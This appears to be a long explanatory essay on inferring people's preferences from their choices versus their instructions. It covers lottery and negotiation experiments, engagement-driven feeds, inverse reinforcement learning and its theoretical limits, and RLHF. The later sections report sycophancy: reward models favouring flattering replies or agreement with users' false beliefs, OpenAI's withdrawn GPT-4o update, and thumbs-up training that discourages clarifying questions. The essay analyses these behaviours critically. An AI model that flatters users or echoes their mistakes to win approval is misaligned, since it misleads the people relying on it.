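The prompts that Claude wrote from each subject's choices did about as well as the choices themselves. Claude's prompts were more than six times as long as the subjects' own and used the words "expected" and "value" far more often, while the subjects wrote more about the "highest" prize and the "chance" of getting it. When Ellis and Huang repeated the exercise with GPT-5.4, their main results held, but the prompts GPT wrote matched only 71% of choices, no better than the subjects' own prompts.

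Ellis and Huang conclude that people have trouble putting their preferences into words, but their result could also mean that people don't fully know their preferences. Someone who has never noticed that she overpays for certainty can't mention it, however well she writes. Claude's prompts were summaries of choices, so their success shows that the information can be expressed in English, but not that the subjects knew it about themselves.

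The results varied widely between people. The agent with the choices did better for 46% of subjects, the agent with the prompt did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Choices had the greatest advantage among people who often showed the inconsistencies associated with the economist Maurice Allais. Such a person might prefer a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but also prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30, even though the second pair is the first with every chance divided by four. For subjects who showed no such pattern, prompts and choices worked about equally well. For each additional pattern, up to a maximum of four, the match rate was 4.1 points lower for the agent with the prompt and 2.6 points lower for the agent with the choices.

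People mostly didn't know which signal served them better. Each subject also decided which of the two agents would act for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the one that matched them better, which is not significantly different from chance. Most had picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so their mistakes came from wrong expectations.

Subjects earned $12 on average, including $5 for finishing, so they had little reason to think hard about a choice or a prompt. A lottery also has only a few prizes and probabilities, all shown on screen, whereas a trip has many features that a person may not think of until they go wrong.

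A more serious limit is that Ellis and Huang treat the later choices as the correct answers. If a subject misjudges the odds in the same way both times, the agent with her choices gets credit for repeating the mistake, while an agent prompted with what she would want on reflection loses credit for avoiding it. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when present bias (giving too much weight to the near future) or a wish to look good makes words and behaviour differ. The new lotteries also closely resembled the old ones, which probably favoured the agent that had only examples to work from. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how either agent would handle an unfamiliar kind of decision.

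### Some people's instructions are better than others'

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra gave everyone the same goal, which removed the question of what people want. Participants wrote instructions for AI agents that haggled over a 2020 Toyota Camry, one set for a buyer's agent and one for a seller's. The seller could otherwise trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so any price in between divided $4,000 between them. Without a deal, neither side gained anything. Participants received a thousandth of their average gain across the two roles, so someone whose agents got half the $4,000 each time earned $2. They could run as many trial negotiations as they liked before submitting their instructions.

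The agents had identical goals and the same information about the car, but according to *Agentic Interactions* (2026), outcomes varied at least as much as when people negotiated with each other directly. The personal characteristics of the people who wrote the instructions explained about 17% of the variation, although the agents were told nothing about them. The text of the instructions explained 63%. Better models made little difference. Imas and colleagues call a person's ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues her objective "machine fluency".

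In this experiment, though, machine fluency is partly skill at bargaining. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports about 120,000 negotiations between agents that 253 people had instructed. Agents whose prompts emphasised warmth reached more deals but gained less per deal, while dominant agents gained more. A participant who did badly with the Camry may have described her goal perfectly but had poor ideas about how to haggle. The traveller doesn't need to outbargain anyone, so the differences between people might be smaller for an errand like hers.

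In *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), skilled users kept refining an AI system's output until they got what they needed, while less skilled users tended to accept what it gave them. If an agent that learns from choices counts every accepted result as a preference, it will be most misled about the less skilled users, whose instructions were already the hardest to follow.

### Choices made on impulse

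The lotteries and the car sale at least gave people time to think, but online services record a lot of behaviour that involves little thought. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the problem to a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude the guest would like more, when the guest is hoping someone will take the bowl away. The paper then builds a mathematical model of an online platform whose sole aim is to make its users happy, but which can measure only how long they stay.

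In the model, a user has an impulsive side and a considered side. After each item, such as a short video, the impulsive side goes straight on to the next with probability p, before the considered side can decide. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". The considered side eventually loses interest, and q is the probability after each item that it still wants another. While interested, it gets an average value of v from each item. Each item also means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could have done with the time.

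A session then has two phases. First come the items she wants, 1/(1 − q) of them on average, and each leaves her better off by v − W. After that come the items she watches only on impulse, p/(1 − p) of them on average, and each costs her W. This gives:

- expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)
- expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The considered side decides whether to open the app, and it can foresee how a session will usually turn out. If the first formula is negative, she stays away. Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q starts at 0.8.

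| Videos on offer | p | q | Videos watched | Her utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Hold her interest for longer | 0 | 0.833 | 6 | 3 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 1.5 |
| More moreish still | 0.7 | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Too moreish | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The platform sees her sessions grow from five videos to six in both the second and third rows, but she is better off than at the start in one case and worse off in the other. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can change only moreishness, the level that makes her sessions longest leaves her with zero utility. In this example, that level is a p of about 0.71, at which she watches 7.5 videos. Raising p always lengthens her sessions until it reaches that level, but just above it she quits altogether, and the platform can't tell why from her session lengths.

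In another version of the model, an item's value rises with its moreishness, so session length and utility increase together up to a point. But the longest sessions still give the user no utility.

The model isn't based on data, and it assumes that the considered side is the real person. Someone who thinks an evening of silly videos needs no excuse may object to that. In the first two rows, where p is zero, longer sessions do mean a happier user, so the model doesn't imply that behaviour is always misleading. But the platform can't tell from session lengths which situation it is in, and in general nobody can separate wants from impulses using behaviour without some assumption about how people choose.

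### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranking algorithm with what its users said they wanted. The algorithm ranked posts by predicting what each user would engage with, for example by replying or lingering. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked for each of 806 American users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users saw the two sets mixed together and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to be shown others like it.

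Users rated the algorithm's picks slightly higher overall than the tweets in the chronological set, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political picks 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological set's political tweets. Milli and colleagues report that 62% of the political tweets the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological set, and 46% were hostile to the other political side, compared with 38%. These differences are modest, but Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so anyone judging by behaviour would have expected users to like its choices much more.

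Milli and colleagues then re-sorted each user's pool of about 20 tweets so that the ones the user said they wanted came first. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility toward the user's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. What people say they want after some thought can still reflect their prejudices. Users might have welcomed civil tweets from their opponents if the small pool had contained more of them. The researchers don't recommend discarding engagement data, because platforms have plenty of it and survey answers are scarce.

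A newer study of the same site, now called X, suggests that some kinds of behaviour are much better evidence of people's values than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users about their values and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts people chose to follow fitted their stated values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted correlated negatively with users' values (−0.15), and most of this mismatch was among Democrats.

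Users' likes and reposts also correlated with their values, at between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on the action and the user's party. Their replies hardly did, at −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans, perhaps because people often reply to posts that annoy them. X's algorithm has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues think this weighting may explain why the feed clashes with users' values, but they haven't tested it causally. Their figures on likes, reposts and replies come from only 961 actions by 149 people.

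### Which to believe about the traveller

The traveller's past bookings are probably better evidence than her instructions of how she trades money against time, as long as she paid for them herself, knew what she was getting and took more than a moment to decide. She has made that trade many times and may never have put it into words. If the agent has no suitable record, it can create one by showing her two pairs of tickets and asking her to choose one from each. The choices should be difficult, because Ellis and Huang's agent learned little from easy ones.

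Her instructions are better evidence than her past bookings about anything that makes this trip different, such as her sister's wedding. They can also supply reasons that the record leaves out, such as the duty that took her to Cleveland, and they are her only way to tell the agent that she wants to change. If she asks for help to stop booking tight connections, the agent should treat her long history of them as evidence of the problem, not as a reason to book another.

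People's choices and instructions sometimes conflict, and current models differ in which they follow. In about a quarter of Ellis and Huang's predictions, an agent given a subject's choices disagreed with an agent given her prompt. In these cases, an agent given both sided with the prompt 67% of the time if it ran on Claude and 49% if it ran on GPT-5.4. A traveller who asks for the cheapest flight but has always paid to avoid long layovers might therefore get a different ticket depending on which model her agent uses. If the ticket is nonrefundable, it would be safer for the agent to ask her. It should show her the two itineraries with their prices, since that is the decision she faces. If it asked her to name a price for avoiding the layover, she might contradict her own choice, as Lichtenstein and Slovic's student did.

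## Can what a person wants be worked out from what the person does?

An agent that learns from a traveller's bookings has to infer what she wanted from what she booked. Computer scientists call the general method inverse reinforcement learning, because it works out a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and learns behaviour from it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the method in 2000. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a project that applied it to 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate which routes people like, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

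### From bookings to a reward function

The method has three steps. The first is to record what the person did and what else she could have done. The second is to choose a human model, which is an assumption about how a person's wants produce her behaviour. The third is to search for the reward function that makes the recorded behaviour most probable under that model.

Most researchers use a human model in which people usually pick the better option but sometimes don't. The probability of an option is proportional to exp(β × its utility), where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. With two options, A and B, this gives:

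- probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (utility of A − utility of B)))

The number β measures how reliably she picks what is better for her. If β is zero, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she almost always takes the better option. When one decision leads to others, as when driving across a city, the utility of each action includes the value of what follows from it.

Suppose the agent has to estimate what an hour is worth to the traveller from a single booking, in which she chose the $900 flight that takes 24 hours over the $780 flight that takes 61. The agent considers only two values, $1 and $15 an hour, and sets β at 0.01 per dollar. If an hour were worth $1 to her, the slow flight would be better by $83, and she would choose the fast one about 30% of the time. If an hour were worth $15, the fast flight would be better by $435, and she would choose it about 99% of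 the time. Her choice is therefore more than three times as probable at $15 as at $1. A real system compares far more values and uses her whole record.

Economists have used the same formula since the 1970s, but they usually explain the noise differently. They assume that a person who takes the slow flight once has a reason the observer can't see, such as a more convenient airport. Computer scientists more often treat the same booking as a mistake. The formula fits equally well under both explanations, but an agent has grounds to correct the person only if the booking was a mistake.

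### Three explanations for a slice of cake

Suppose a person picks cake over fruit 88% of the time. At least three accounts of her fit this exactly.

| Utility of cake minus utility of fruit | β | Chance of cake | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 88% | she much prefers cake and chooses rather carelessly |
| 1 | 2 | 88% | she slightly prefers cake and chooses more carefully |
| −2 | −1 | 88% | she prefers fruit and tends to pick what she likes less |

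The formula uses only the product of β and the utility gap, which is 2 in every row. The three accounts would therefore fit her choices equally well even if we watched her choose a thousand more desserts.

An agent that only orders dessert can ignore the difference between the first two rows, because it should order cake in either case. The difference matters when the agent has to weigh cake against something else, such as a long queue. If β is the same for all her choices, the agent can compare her liking for cake with her dislike of queues. But she may choose flights carefully and desserts carelessly, in which case β differs between choices and the agent can't make that comparison.

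If the third row is right, the agent should order fruit. That row would be absurd as a description of everything a person does, but a dieter might well describe her own record with desserts that way. Sen objected that people sometimes choose out of duty, so a human model may need to account for that as well as for error and carelessness.

### Why more watching does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem is general. They describe a person as a reward function paired with a human model, which they call a planner, that turns the reward function into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some human model connects the two. The one-line proof uses a human model in which the person would behave the same way whatever she wanted.

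Some of the pairs that fit are plainly silly. In one, the traveller wants nothing and books flights regardless. In another, she always wants exactly what she does, so she has never made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann also take a sensible friend's account of her and reverse both halves. Everything she seemed to want becomes something she wants to avoid, and the human model becomes one in which she pursues the opposite of what she wants. The two reversals cancel out, so the new pair predicts exactly the same bookings.

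More observation cannot break this kind of tie, though it can resolve some other ambiguities. If people always chose what was best for them, an observer could rule out many wrong reward functions by watching them in enough different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails when people make mistakes of an unknown kind. They assume that the agent has been given what the person would do in every possible situation, which is more information than it could ever have. All the pairs predict this behaviour correctly, so no further observation could separate them. Whatever the agent then does, there is a reward function that fits the person's behaviour and under which the agent's loss is at least half the worst possible.

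Scientists also break ties by preferring the simpler explanation, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A pair that fits the person's behaviour needs only one short extra instruction to generate that behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does the same. The silly pairs add only a few lines to that shortest program, so they are about as simple as a fitting pair can be. Reversing the sensible account takes little more than two minus signs, so Occam's razor can't be used to choose between that account and its opposite.

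They also conjecture that the sensible account is more complicated than the silly ones, because it has to specify when people go wrong and by how much. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account also has to specify which behaviour counts as going wrong, and people's views on that differ between cultures and can change when someone argues with them.

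One possible way around this problem is to measure simplicity in a programming language that makes the sensible pair short, but this builds the answer into the language. Some people have suggested requiring the reward function and the human model to be about equally complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that one could divide all situations into two groups and use a different silly pair for each, which spreads the complexity between the reward function and the human model as evenly as desired.

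They conclude that an agent needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about what people want, or what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it, that nobody can deduce from observation alone. They connect this to David Hume's argument that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. A simple example is the assumption that β is positive for most of a person's choices, which rules out the third account of the cake eater, at least as a description of her whole life.

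In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker with Bob and calls his bet. She may want the money and have concluded from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and have guessed from his confident play that he has the better hand. Both explanations predict the same move, but they attribute opposite wants to her. An observer who could read the procedure in Alice's head might see whether it starts from the cards or from Bob's manner, but would have to assume that its parts mean what they seem to mean. In practice, it would help to watch her play when she knows Bob's hand, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that interpreting her play this way already relies on many assumptions about people.

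The method can still be useful despite the theorem, because almost nobody disputes the assumptions that exclude the silliest pairs. The difficulty is with behaviour that sensible people interpret differently, such as the dieter's cake or the traveller's tight connections, where the answer depends mostly on the human model.

### When the human model is wrong

Suppose the traveller's tight connection saves her two hours, worth $30 to her, and missing it would cost her $400. She thinks she has a 2% chance of missing it, so she expects to lose only $8 and books it. The true chance is 15%, which makes the expected loss $60. An agent that assumes she knows the true chance will infer from her booking that a missed connection costs her less than $200, and will keep booking tight ones. If the agent knew she believed the chance was 2%, it would infer only that the cost is below $1,500, which is true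 but not very informative.

More bookings would make this worse. The noisy-choice formula treats errors as random, so an error she made every time would look like a firm preference.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the standard human models are harmless. They assume unlimited data, so any remaining mistake comes from the human model. In their looser sense, a human model is robust to an error if the system still learns a reward function that recommends the same behaviour as the true one. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, summarise the result for the noisy-choice model, which is robust in this sense only if the person takes the best action more often than any other. How the person errs the rest of the time hardly matters. The traveller fails this condition because she usually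 books the tight connection.

Simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) show the same weakness. When the simulated person had some other bias, such as short-sightedness, assuming noisy choice led to very poor inferences, including in a driving task. But in many cases, assuming the right type of bias was enough, even if the assumed strength was wrong. An agent that knew the traveller underestimates the risk of missing connections might therefore do much better, even with only a rough idea of how far she underestimates it.

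In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a nearly correct human model gives a nearly correct reward function. Their first result shows that it need not when actions vary continuously, such as turning a steering wheel. For any human model and any finite record of actions, they can construct a hypothetical person who differs from the model by as little as they like, but whose inferred reward function has a squared error more than half the largest possible. This person departs from the model only at the exact actions on record. For example, a driver might be oddly likely to turn the wheel by precisely 12.37 degrees, but no more likely than usual to turn it by 12.36. This makes little difference across all possible angles, but the agent learns only from the recorded ones.

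Nobody drives like that, and Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice. They prove a more encouraging result for people whose behaviour responds smoothly to what they want:

- expected squared error in the reward function ≤ (2/c) × average error in the human model

The error in the human model is the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. Here it compares what the person actually does with what the model predicts for someone who has her true reward function, averaged over the situations she meets. Roughly speaking, c is larger when her behaviour is more sensitive to what she wants. Halving the error in the human model halves the limit on the error in the reward function.

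Roughly, the smoothness condition means that making something more rewarding never makes a person less inclined to choose it. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. The condition fails in some simple navigation problems, but Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases satisfy it. In simple grid worlds and a video game about landing a spacecraft, small errors in the human model did not produce large errors in the inferred reward function. This also held with data from real players.

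This result doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, because to find out whether a human model is nearly right, someone has to know what the person wants and check what behaviour the model predicts from those wants. The reversed account of the traveller predicts every booking she makes, even though its human model is about as wrong as it could be. The theorem shows that improving a human model is worthwhile, but developers need some other way to know that they have improved it.

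### Practising on known goals

One way is to observe people whose goals are already known. A researcher could ask people to book trips for an imaginary passenger who values an hour at $15, and see which mistakes they make. Schwarzer and colleagues do without an explicit human model. They train a neural network on examples of behaviour paired with the correct rewards, so that it learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour. In principle, it can infer a goal both from gestures that only hint at it and from clumsy attempts to reach it.

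Researchers have proved that, with enough data and under standard assumptions, no other method could do better than theirs on the same kind of behaviour. Their system scored close to the maximum on an earlier test of inference from flawed behaviour. In simulated robot tasks, it inferred rewards about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed.

The method requires the behaviour in use to come from the same distribution as the behaviour in training. Someone may calculate carefully when booking for an imaginary passenger, then book her own holiday in a hurry. A researcher also can't assign her the personal circumstances that could affect her real choice, such as a bad back or a sister's wedding. The method still relies on normative assumptions, because somebody had to decide the correct reward for each training example.

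Known rewards can also help researchers measure people's biases, though some are harder to measure than others. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 drivers who differed in how readily they overlooked traffic cones, ice and parked cars. The researchers could estimate a tendency to ignore cones fairly accurately from the driving. A tendency to ignore parked cars could do the most damage, but it was harder to detect because the penalty for hitting one was so large that drivers usually paid attention anyway.

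### What economists assume

Economists who infer what people want from their behaviour usually state their assumptions. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which researchers assumed that a server wants only to win the game. This let them infer what the players believed about where to serve. Few people would object to that assumption, but no assumption about what someone planning a holiday wants is as obvious.

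Even when the human model is correct, behaviour doesn't fully determine the reward function. If a person has three options in a situation, the observer can learn how much better each one is than the others, but not how good any of them is. Economists often deal with this by assuming a reward for one option in every situation, for instance that staying at home is worth zero. Rawat and Rust warn that this is "far from innocuous". If the assumption is wrong, the estimated rewards are wrong too, even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly.

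The mistake may do no harm until circumstances change. Suppose one reward function gives the traveller nothing for changing planes in Chicago. Another gives her 5 points for boarding the morning flight to Chicago and takes 5 points away when she boards the flight out. If everyone who changes planes in Chicago also leaves again, the two functions predict the same bookings (ignoring the short delay between the flights). If the airline then reroutes the morning flight through Denver, the second function still awards the 5 points but no longer takes them away, so an agent that uses it will start to favour that flight.

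Watching people in a second environment can solve this problem. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two sufficiently different environments are enough to determine the rewards, apart from a constant added to all of them. The proof assumes that we know how the person makes decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann, who say that more environments don't help, assume nothing about this. If the agent knows how the traveller makes decisions, it can learn more about what she wants by seeing her book under different conditions. Otherwise, the reversed account will still fit every new booking.

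### People who are still learning

Most models of human behavior also assume that a person knows what she likes, which is often untrue of someone trying a new kind of film or holiday. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer about a person's preferences while she is still learning them, and prove results for two kinds of learner.

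The first kind eventually does almost as well, on average, as if she had always picked the best option. An observer can learn which option she likes best, but generally can't learn anything reliable about how much she likes the others. If she watches thrillers every night, she may dislike everything else, or she may like all films equally and see no reason to change. If no thrillers were available, an agent would need to know which is true.

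The second kind of person keeps choosing noisily, following the usual formula, while her estimates of what she likes become more accurate. Her less frequent choices show how she ranks the other options, so an observer can recover all her preferences by counting how often she picks each one. If she learns at a typical rate, the observer's average error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of choices, so halving the error takes about four times as many choices. The error falls more slowly when she rarely chooses some of the options.

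An observer can therefore learn more from someone who chooses less reliably, provided that her lapses follow the formula. The proof also assumes that the observer knows β and that the person choosing eventually learns what she likes. The traveller may never learn the truth about tight connections if she has been lucky so far. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the formula doesn't capture the limits on how well people can reason.

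### Teaching people to fit the model

Developers could ask people to adjust to the human model instead of adjusting the model to people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried this with a simple delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Players learned what everything in the game was worth, then compared pairs of short routes. Two sensible ways to judge a route are by the points it collects and by how far it departs from the best possible play. A route that picks up a few coins may beat one that heads straight for the destination on the first measure but lose to it on the second.

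When the researchers displayed one of these measures beside each route, people's answers matched it more closely than a control group's did. Teaching people to calculate a measure themselves also brought their answers closer to it. But when people trained in the delivery game moved to a spaceship game, only those who had learned to count points kept to their training. The researchers suspect that the other measure was too tiring to calculate, and people's answers were already fairly close to it without any training. Changing only the wording of the question helped in some settings but not others.

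Better answers didn't always lead to better reward functions. After people learned to count points, their answers fitted the point-counting model more closely, but the reward functions learned from those answers performed comparatively poorly.

This approach avoids the theorem's problem in one respect, because a person who agrees to answer according to a rule, and does so, makes the human model correct. But she must answer questions deliberately, so the approach can't help an agent interpret her old bookings. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could also check their results because they had told everyone what the points were worth. With a person's own wants, it would be harder to tell whether the training had improved her answers or merely made them more uniform.

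### Do language models already know how to read people?

People interpret one another's behaviour without any formula, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to people too. Since people often agree about who is behaving irrationally, they must share normative assumptions. Human writing, from novels to travel-forum complaints about badly chosen flights, is full of judgements that rely on these assumptions. A language model that predicts such text well has presumably learned to predict how people would interpret behaviour. An agent might then use these assumptions without anyone having to write them down.

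This argument is more promising than the theorem may make it look, because the training text contains people's verdicts on behaviour as well as descriptions of it. Writing a verdict is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to it too, and someone still has to assume that a traveller who says she regrets a booking is giving good evidence of what she wanted. But most people would accept this single assumption, and it is much easier to state than a complete theory of human error.

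Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, built a system that uses a language model to infer a person's goals from conversation. It treats the goals as uncertain and represents them as sentences rather than as numbers for a fixed list of features. In their example, a shopper asks for cake ingredients, then mentions a vanilla cake for 12, and later rules out dairy. After each exchange, the system proposes possible sets of goals and drops the least likely. It asks a language model which of two sets fits the conversation better, and tallies each set's wins and losses over many comparisons. It acts on the sets that win often enough and can ask the shopper about the others.

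The comparisons work well if the right answer is on the list. In a test with 30 multiple-choice questions, the system chose correctly every time from 20 candidates that included rewordings of the right answer. When it had to generate the candidates itself, it was right a third of the time, about the same as a model that simply answered the question. This suggests that thinking of what a person might want is harder than choosing among the possibilities, although the test was small and used quiz answers rather than goals.

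In trials with shopping, household and programming tasks, at least one version of the system did as well as or better than agents that kept no list of goals. But language models simulated the users and scored the results. If these models all make the same mistakes about how people behave, the agent could correctly infer what its simulated users want and still misread real ones. Ma and colleagues compared some of the scores with those of human judges, and the two mostly ranked the methods in the same order. However, the judges rated how well the agent served a written profile, not whether real shoppers got what they wanted.

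Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, which involved real people, scored agents on how well they predicted choices. That test cannot distinguish between Armstrong and Mindermann's rival accounts, because they all predict the same choices.

Better evidence would come from cases where similar behaviour has different causes. The traveller pays extra to stop in Cleveland because of a duty, but books tight connections because of a mistake. Researchers could collect many such habits from real people, give each person the relevant facts, and ask some time later which habits they would keep. An agent that had seen only the behaviour and its circumstances would then have to predict the answers. It should predict them better than the noisy-choice formula does, and ideally as well as the person's friends do. Some habits should be too new or too local to appear in the training text, since otherwise the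 model might just be repeating familiar advice. The agent should also have to book something, because a model can describe a mistake correctly and still repeat it when it acts.

Even a very good score would show only that the model shares people's assumptions, not that the assumptions are right. That may be enough for an agent acting for one person, as long as it shares her assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. A model trained on everyone's writing may adopt the most common assumptions in it, so researchers should score the model separately for people who don't share them.

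## What happens when people's approval is what the agent is trained to get?

Language models pick up many assumptions about people from ordinary text, but developers also train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People say which of a model's answers they prefer, and training makes answers of that kind more common. Developers have used this method for ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other models. It makes people's approval a training target, so a model can learn to flatter people or hide its mistakes if that wins approval.

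### From comparisons to a score

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company starts with a model that has learned to predict text and trains it on examples of ideal answers. In the last stage, the model answers prompts, and the company scores each answer using one or more reward signals and trains the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

One common signal is a reward model, which predicts how people would judge answers that nobody has rated. To build one, developers show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then fit the model's rewards to these choices with the noisy-choice formula used for flight bookings, replacing the difference in utility with the difference in reward and setting β to 1. Under this formula, people choose an answer half the time when both rewards are equal, 73% of the time when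 its reward is 1 point higher, and 95% of the time when it is 3 points higher.

Developers usually also penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the known result of doing this perfectly:

- new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability × exp(k × reward)

The number k measures how hard the training pushes toward high scores.

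### Two replies about a connection

Suppose the traveller asks whether 40 minutes is long enough to change planes in Chicago. One reply says that it is risky and suggests a later flight. The other says that an experienced traveller like her will be fine, and mentions the risk in its last line. The rater's score in effect adds together how useful and how flattering each reply is.

| Reply | Usefulness | Flattery | Rating |
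|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Flattering | 5 | 4 | 9 |

The flattering reply is worse but would win 73% of comparisons. If the model wrote the flattering reply 10% of the time before training and the plain one the rest of the time, training would raise the flattering reply's share to 23% with k at 1, 69% with k at 3, and 94% with k at 5.

The rating is still a reasonable guide in many cases. Among replies with equal flattery, the most useful one always gets the highest rating. But training favours whatever scores highest, and flattery is much easier to add than usefulness. A model that already gives the best advice it can can still raise its score by praising the traveller more. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the agent's goal left out something the person cared about. Here the rating includes something the traveller wouldn't want to count, and training optimizes for it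 just as strongly.

Sycophancy is telling people what pleases them at the expense of what is true or useful to them. Shapira and colleagues study one form of it, agreement with a user's false belief. They prove that training increases this form on a given prompt exactly when agreeing replies have a higher average value of exp(k × reward) than correcting ones. Because the exponential gives extra weight to very high scores, a few agreeing replies that raters love can outweigh many that they dislike when k is large. The size of the increase also depends on how often the model agreed with the mistake before training, and is small if it almost never did.

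The researchers then tested public reward models on factual questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they scored 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. On these questions, when the researchers generated several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, the chosen reply agreed with the mistake more often as the number of replies grew. On the other questions, generating more replies made agreement less common. Overall, a model trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model was more sycophantic than it was before that training.

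Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because someone who holds a false belief may prefer the answer that repeats it. For example, a traveller who thinks 40 minutes is plenty is a poor judge of the two replies about Chicago. This possibility matters for agents because the principal who rates an agent's work is usually the one who asked for it.

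They also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward for agreeing replies. In the example, the penalty would be 1 point, just enough to make the flattering reply's reward equal to the plain one's. But the developer would need to detect agreement reliably, which is hard because people often imply their opinions without stating them. If the detector makes systematic errors, training can teach the agent to exploit them too.

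### The update OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI acknowledged that the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

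The two replies about Chicago show how this could happen suddenly. Suppose the developer adds a second score that measures usefulness alone, multiplied by a weight w. The plain reply then gets 8 + 8w and the flattering one gets 9 + 5w, so the plain reply wins as long as w is more than a third. If the developer gradually reduced w from 1, the plain reply would keep winning until w fell to a third, and below that the flattering one would win.

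Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a return to the previous version that took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

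The trial with users was a poor check because it measured some of the same things as the training. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model to get better ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would probably do well. The testers, who relied on their own judgement of how the model should behave, noticed that something was wrong. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and doesn't report retraining the model without the new signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from training on the ratings.

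*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports similar trouble with another chat product. Models predicting users' thumbs-ups agreed well with the team's main reward model when comparing versions of the product, but they were unsuitable as a direct training target. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the AI was thanking them or wishing them good night, so the predictions favoured pleasantries. Users also tended to skip the button when the AI asked a clarifying question and press it after the final answer, so the predictions favoured long answers over questions. Training an agent on thumbs-ups could therefore discourage it from asking questions, and in AuthorizationBench, agents that consulted the principal before finishing overstepped less often.

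### What Claude's users approved of

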